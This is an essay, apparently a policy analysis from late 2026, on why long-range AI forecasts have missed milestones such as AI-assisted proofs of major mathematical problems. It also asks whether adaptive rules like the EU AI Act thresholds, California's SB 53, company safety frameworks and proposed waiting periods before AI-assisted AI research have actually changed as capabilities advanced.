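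Forecasts made by other methods have been no steadier. Alexander describes a Metaculus question about when an AI would be able to pass a university entrance exam, resolve ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The crowd's forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason and then fell to a new low in April 2022, the month Google published a paper on a larger language model. The paper mostly confirmed a trend that forecasters already knew about.

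Forecasts from explicit models can also shift by more than a decade. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI that used as much computing power as a human brain, and got a median of 2052. Two years later Cotra's median was 2040. Part of the change came from correcting an input to the model, the cost of computing, but part came from Cotra being impressed by GPT.

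### Forecasts of AI mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI reaching a milestone before a distant forecast date. In the 2016 survey, the median date for AI proving theorems that a top journal would publish was 2066. In the 2022 survey, it was 2037. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked about long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and the answer was 27 years, or about 2050. According to Todd, the forecast in December 2024 was about 2054, so the expected date had moved later even as the event came closer.

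OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after that last survey. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous problem in mathematics.

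Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed it. Alpöge steered the search, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof meets LEAP's test, which also counted substantial help from AI, though a strict reader might call it a joint result.

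Mathematicians were surprised too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses to a batch of results that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. One contributor, Tim Santens, had considered a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who forecast such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

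The median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. A median leaves half the probability for earlier dates, though, and some forecasts that covered a wider range of dates look better. Respondents in 2016 who expected publishable theorems in 2066 also gave them a 10% chance by 2026, so they considered what happened unlikely but possible. LEAP's 10% for a Millennium problem by 2027 was similar, and its median expert gave 60% by 2040, as Murphy and colleagues report. Sarma and colleagues note that the panellists disagreed widely: for 2040, a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. A planner who read only the median date would have ignored the possibility of such an early result. One who read the 10% might have asked what to do if it happened, which was worth asking because the same AI abilities turned out to threaten some current cryptography.

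Todd says his forecast was too low partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which AI was learning to do, and having new ideas. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, but it could be wider in fields where no program can check the answer. The forecasting error in mathematics is therefore only limited evidence that long-range forecasts about accountancy or medicine are equally wrong.

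### Today's long-range dates

The main current forecasts use different definitions:

| Forecasters | What must exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines that could do the same for every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | AGI: a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050 |
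| LEAP's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

LEAP's figures assume that AGI arrives this century. Its definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, so it should be easier to meet than the AI researchers' definition. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date, even after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The difference must come from who answered and how the organisers asked, because an easier definition should have led to an earlier date. An official who needs a date for office work can't assume that the forecast with the closest definition is the most accurate.

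Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and even a decade without AGI would leave much of the disagreement between forecasters unresolved. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so each forecaster gets only one result. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 5%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 95 to 50, or less than two to one.

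The low probabilities that older surveys gave to early dates have the same weakness. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Its absence is little evidence against their forecast, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

### Too early or too late?

Forecasting errors have changed direction over time. Simon and Minsky expected machines to match human abilities decades too soon. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the overall pace of progress through 2023, though some milestones came earlier than they predicted and others later. Those surveyed in 2022 and 2024 expected much slower progress in language and mathematics than occurred.

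Part of this shift from optimism to pessimism comes from comparing early statements by enthusiasts with recent medians from hundreds of people. Also, as with Todd's scoring of forecasts for 2026, milestones that arrive early can be counted before those that arrive late, because all but one of the 2022 survey's median dates fall in 2025 or later. Neither point explains a miss of 28 years, but together they make the shift look sharper than it was.

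Accuracy depends as much on the subject of the forecast as on how far ahead it looks. In the 2016 survey, the milestones that came early were mostly about language and code, while the overdue ones included folding laundry and several games. This division is an old one, since computers beat the world chess champion decades before any robot could tidy a bedroom. A planner would do better to expect early surprises in work that consists of text, code or proofs, and to allow more time for physical work.

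Alexander warns against correcting every forecast for the latest error, because people who call a forecast unreliable usually go on to assume that it is wrong in the direction they already favoured. Someone who had learned caution from Simon and Minsky and lengthened the 2016 timelines by half would have made them less accurate. Subtracting 28 years from every forecast because of the Riemann hypothesis error would put high-level machine intelligence in 2019, but it did not arrive then.

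More of the 2016 forecasts can soon be checked. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to be able to drive a truck by 2027 and work as a retail salesperson by 2031. They did not expect it to be able to work as a surgeon until 2053.

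## Whether policies do change when milestones arrive

Forecasts have missed important AI milestones at every forecasting range. Policies that can be changed as evidence comes in are therefore appealing, but they help only if someone changes them. By the end of 2026, the European Union, California, the US government and two leading AI companies had all had occasion to do so.

### The AI Act's compute threshold

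The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication).

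A threshold like this goes out of date in two ways. Training runs get bigger, so it covers more models each year. Algorithms also improve, so developers can reach the same ability with less computation, and some models that it would once have covered fall below it. Suppose a model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024, and the computation needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year. By 2026, an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold.

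These problems call for opposite corrections. Limiting the rules to the few most advanced models means raising the threshold, while covering every model as dangerous as those of 2024 means lowering it. Article 51 allows either change, because it requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (full text at ai-act-law.eu).

The procedure is quick by legal standards. The Commission adopts a delegated act, which is a change that the original law authorised it to make. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period to six months. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

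The Commission's page still gives the original threshold of 10²⁵. Keeping it may be sensible, because it still covers the leading models and the Commission can add others individually. But it also means nobody has yet tested the most flexible part of the Act.

The Act's review clauses are slower. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A report on some broader parts of the law is due by August 2028, and an evaluation of the whole law by August 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, it will come before both deadlines.

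### Dates that moved

The EU did change its timetable. The Act's obligations start in stages, and those for "high-risk" uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, Euronews (2025) reported. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and were the Act's first formal amendments, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* lists the new dates:

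| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside other products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the high-risk rules because it wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first, and these weren't ready. The delay was therefore a response to the EU's own slow preparations rather than to an AI milestone. The regulatory sandboxes will also start a year late.

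The Commission's original proposal was closer to a trigger. The high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than the new dates in the table. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the dates. This gave companies more certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are finished early.

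The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the original Act. It still came only nine days before the August deadline, "at the very last minute" according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Until then, companies had to prepare for rules they expected not to apply, and afterwards many had to revise their compliance plans.

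The Omnibus also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal in early 2026 over images made with the chatbot Grok. It gives the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role as well, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legislators can therefore respond to a visible harm within a year, at least when a suitable bill is already before parliament.

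### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, described in a California State Assembly analysis as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for their methods.

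By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the law's definitions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But the department can only advise. A new definition passed by the legislature in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but it has no fixed date by which it must decide. California must review its definitions every year but can change them only by passing a new law. A legislature could fairly easily combine California's annual deadline with the EU's procedure.

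SB 53 is more flexible where it lets companies set their own thresholds. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and must publish a reason for any material change within 30 days. A company can therefore update its thresholds much faster than the state could, but it can also loosen them.

A sunset clause forces a decision without anyone having to define a milestone, because the law ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. But the record outside AI is discouraging. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. A US law that protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025 for about six weeks because Congress hadn't agreed on an extension, not because anyone had concluded that companies no longer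 needed the protection.

### OpenAI's risk levels

AI companies can change their rules without a vote, so they should find it easiest to adapt. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The company could release a model rated medium, but one rated high needed safeguards that reduced the remaining risk to medium.

Three of those ratings rose in 2025, according to the AI Digest survey. Cybersecurity and model autonomy rose from low to medium, which required no new safeguards because OpenAI could release medium-risk models anyway. The increase to high for biological and chemical weapons led OpenAI to release ChatGPT agent that July with extra monitoring and restrictions on dangerous biology. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

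OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, before any model reached the high level. It planned to address persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. This is defensible, since the harm from persuasion depends heavily on who sends the messages and to whom. But OpenAI never had to meet the obligation a high rating would have created. The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

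### Anthropic's research threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. A company can meet it in two ways. Either it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

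The second route applies if Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing to sell shares to the public that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself.

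Acting on an expectation makes sense when measurements arrive late. By the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, developers have already done the research behind it. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to spot a significant acceleration until afterwards. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted version, which is too close to 2 for any available measurement to distinguish. METR thought the acceleration could plausibly have reached 2 by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's announcement came almost four months after mid-July.

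Outsiders, however, can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no announcement apart from the filing, so anyone who followed only Anthropic's policy page would have missed it.

By the end of the month, Anthropic had made several changes, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports:

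- It delayed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.
- It began moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.
- It adopted a 14-day wait before using any model that advances the frontier for research on future models.

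These changes are larger than those any other threshold has brought so far, but it isn't clear that the threshold caused them. Zinner lists measures the policy planned for this point, including records of all critical development work, security research, systematic alignment tests of the models and better internal searches for "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards. None of these measures is a delay. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had already finished the jailbreak work on 6 October, nearly three months before its target date.

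In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its current policy treats the most demanding steps as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic did slow down a little, which was more than its policy required. But a government can't plan around a delay that depended on the company's discretion.

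### The US government in June 2026

The American government moved faster than any legislature. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licences, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6's initial release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

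Compared with an adaptive pathway, the June action was improvised, because the published policy was voluntary and the tool came from a different area of law. It was not necessarily a mistake, since governments need some way to deal with a danger that nobody listed beforehand, and the action took effect at once and lasted only 19 days.

An improvised response can become an adaptive policy if officials explain afterwards what they reacted to and what would make them act again. They hadn't done this by early November, when, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A company preparing a model for 2027 couldn't tell from the June case which abilities might lead to another withdrawal.

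### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to replace such improvisation with a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. But he opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

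How much a wait slows progress depends on how useful the new model is. In this invented example, the research for each new generation takes 270 days if researchers use only the old model. They use the old model during the wait and switch to the new one afterwards.

| Effect of the new model on research speed | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 180 days | 185 days | 200 days | 210 days |
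| 10 times as fast | 27 days | 40 days | 81 days | 108 days |

If the new model is only moderately helpful, a 90-day wait delays the next generation by 30 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. The rule therefore slows the feedback loop only slightly while the loop is weak, and sharply once it is strong. This is an advantage over a trigger, because nobody has to decide when the loop has become dangerous. Anthropic's 14-day version would do little, since a company whose research was ten times as fast could still produce about nine generations a year.

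Judging by BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic chose a 14-day wait, shorter than its chief executive recommends, because of competition. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its lead with every generation. Amodei has said the 14-day wait is an experiment and may lengthen.

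The proposal has had mixed support. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A day later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in asking for strict limits. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, which differs from accepting a wait.

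David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they regulate, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That is a fair objection to compulsory audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is a less convincing objection to the waiting period, which would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models.

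Another objection is that the industry shouldn't design its own restraints. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out that bank inspectors matter because governments can punish banks, while METR can't punish Anthropic. Amodei partly answered this in his November plan by suggesting that the government could block training or releases. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead on 19 November.

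The hardest problem may be writing the rule. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would involve, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version later unless someone works out the details now. A waiting period needs a definition of a "much stronger" model. If the definition is too loose, a company could make ten small improvements and never have to wait. The waiting period also needs someone inside the company to check that researchers aren't using the new model early, which is a good reason to combine it with Amodei's resident evaluators.

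### How triggers fail

A trigger stops working when its test becomes too easy. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the automatic tests for dangerous research ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's measurements of task length had a similar problem from May, so a law that made testing compulsory at 80 hours would have lacked a reliable measure for months, just when officials needed one. Officials can reduce this risk by paying for harder tests well before they need them.

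Companies may also rewrite a threshold shortly before it applies. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. About a week earlier, it had dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since defending against its own engineers is extremely difficult. But outsiders can't put much trust in a threshold if the company can lower the requirement when it is about to fall short. A notice period of, for example, six months before changes took effect would still let a company correct mistakes, but would make it harder to avoid an obligation that was about to apply.

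Developers also hold most of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. A government could require companies to show the full evidence to an agency that keeps it from competitors and publishes only its conclusion. California's SB 53 has companies describe their own methods, so the state depends heavily on what they choose to report.

Rules can also be slower than the milestone. In the essay Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. METR's middle estimate of the doubling time, 131 days, gives a rough idea of how far AI could move during each legal process:

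| Process | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, after the Commission adopts it | 3–6 months | 1.6–2.6 times |
| Amendment to the AI Act, at the speed of the Omnibus | 8 months | 3.8 times |
| New SB 53 definition, after a January recommendation | 12 months | 6.9 times |

These times leave out the months officials need to notice a problem and draft a response. Even so, the EU's delegated act is fast enough for many purposes, and is slow mainly when nobody starts the process.

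### The cost of fixed and changeable rules

Everyone can plan around fixed rules, but the rules become expensive when the facts change. If the EU had kept its original date of August 2026, companies would have had to guess how to meet requirements that had no finished standards, and then perhaps redo the work.

Postponing a deadline makes the next one less believable, however. Suppose preparing on time costs a company €400,000 more than waiting, because it may have to redo some of the work, while missing a deadline that holds costs €1 million. The company should prepare only if it thinks the deadline has more than a 40% chance of holding. It might have put that chance at 80% before the Omnibus, but if its estimate is now 30%, it will wait. When enough companies wait, too few are ready, and legislators come under pressure to postpone again.

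The companies that prepared early lose the most, and they are the ones a regulator most wants to encourage. The EU could protect them by promising that anyone who has already met the old requirements won't have to do more for a year or two after the new date.

Changeable rules are easier to rely on when the law sets out in advance which parts can change, who can change them and how much notice companies will get. The EU's compute threshold comes close to this, because companies know that the Commission can change the number and that Parliament and the Council then have at least three months to object. But nothing in the Act indicated that the high-risk deadlines might change. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models gave companies the least to plan with, because they had been told that the system was voluntary.
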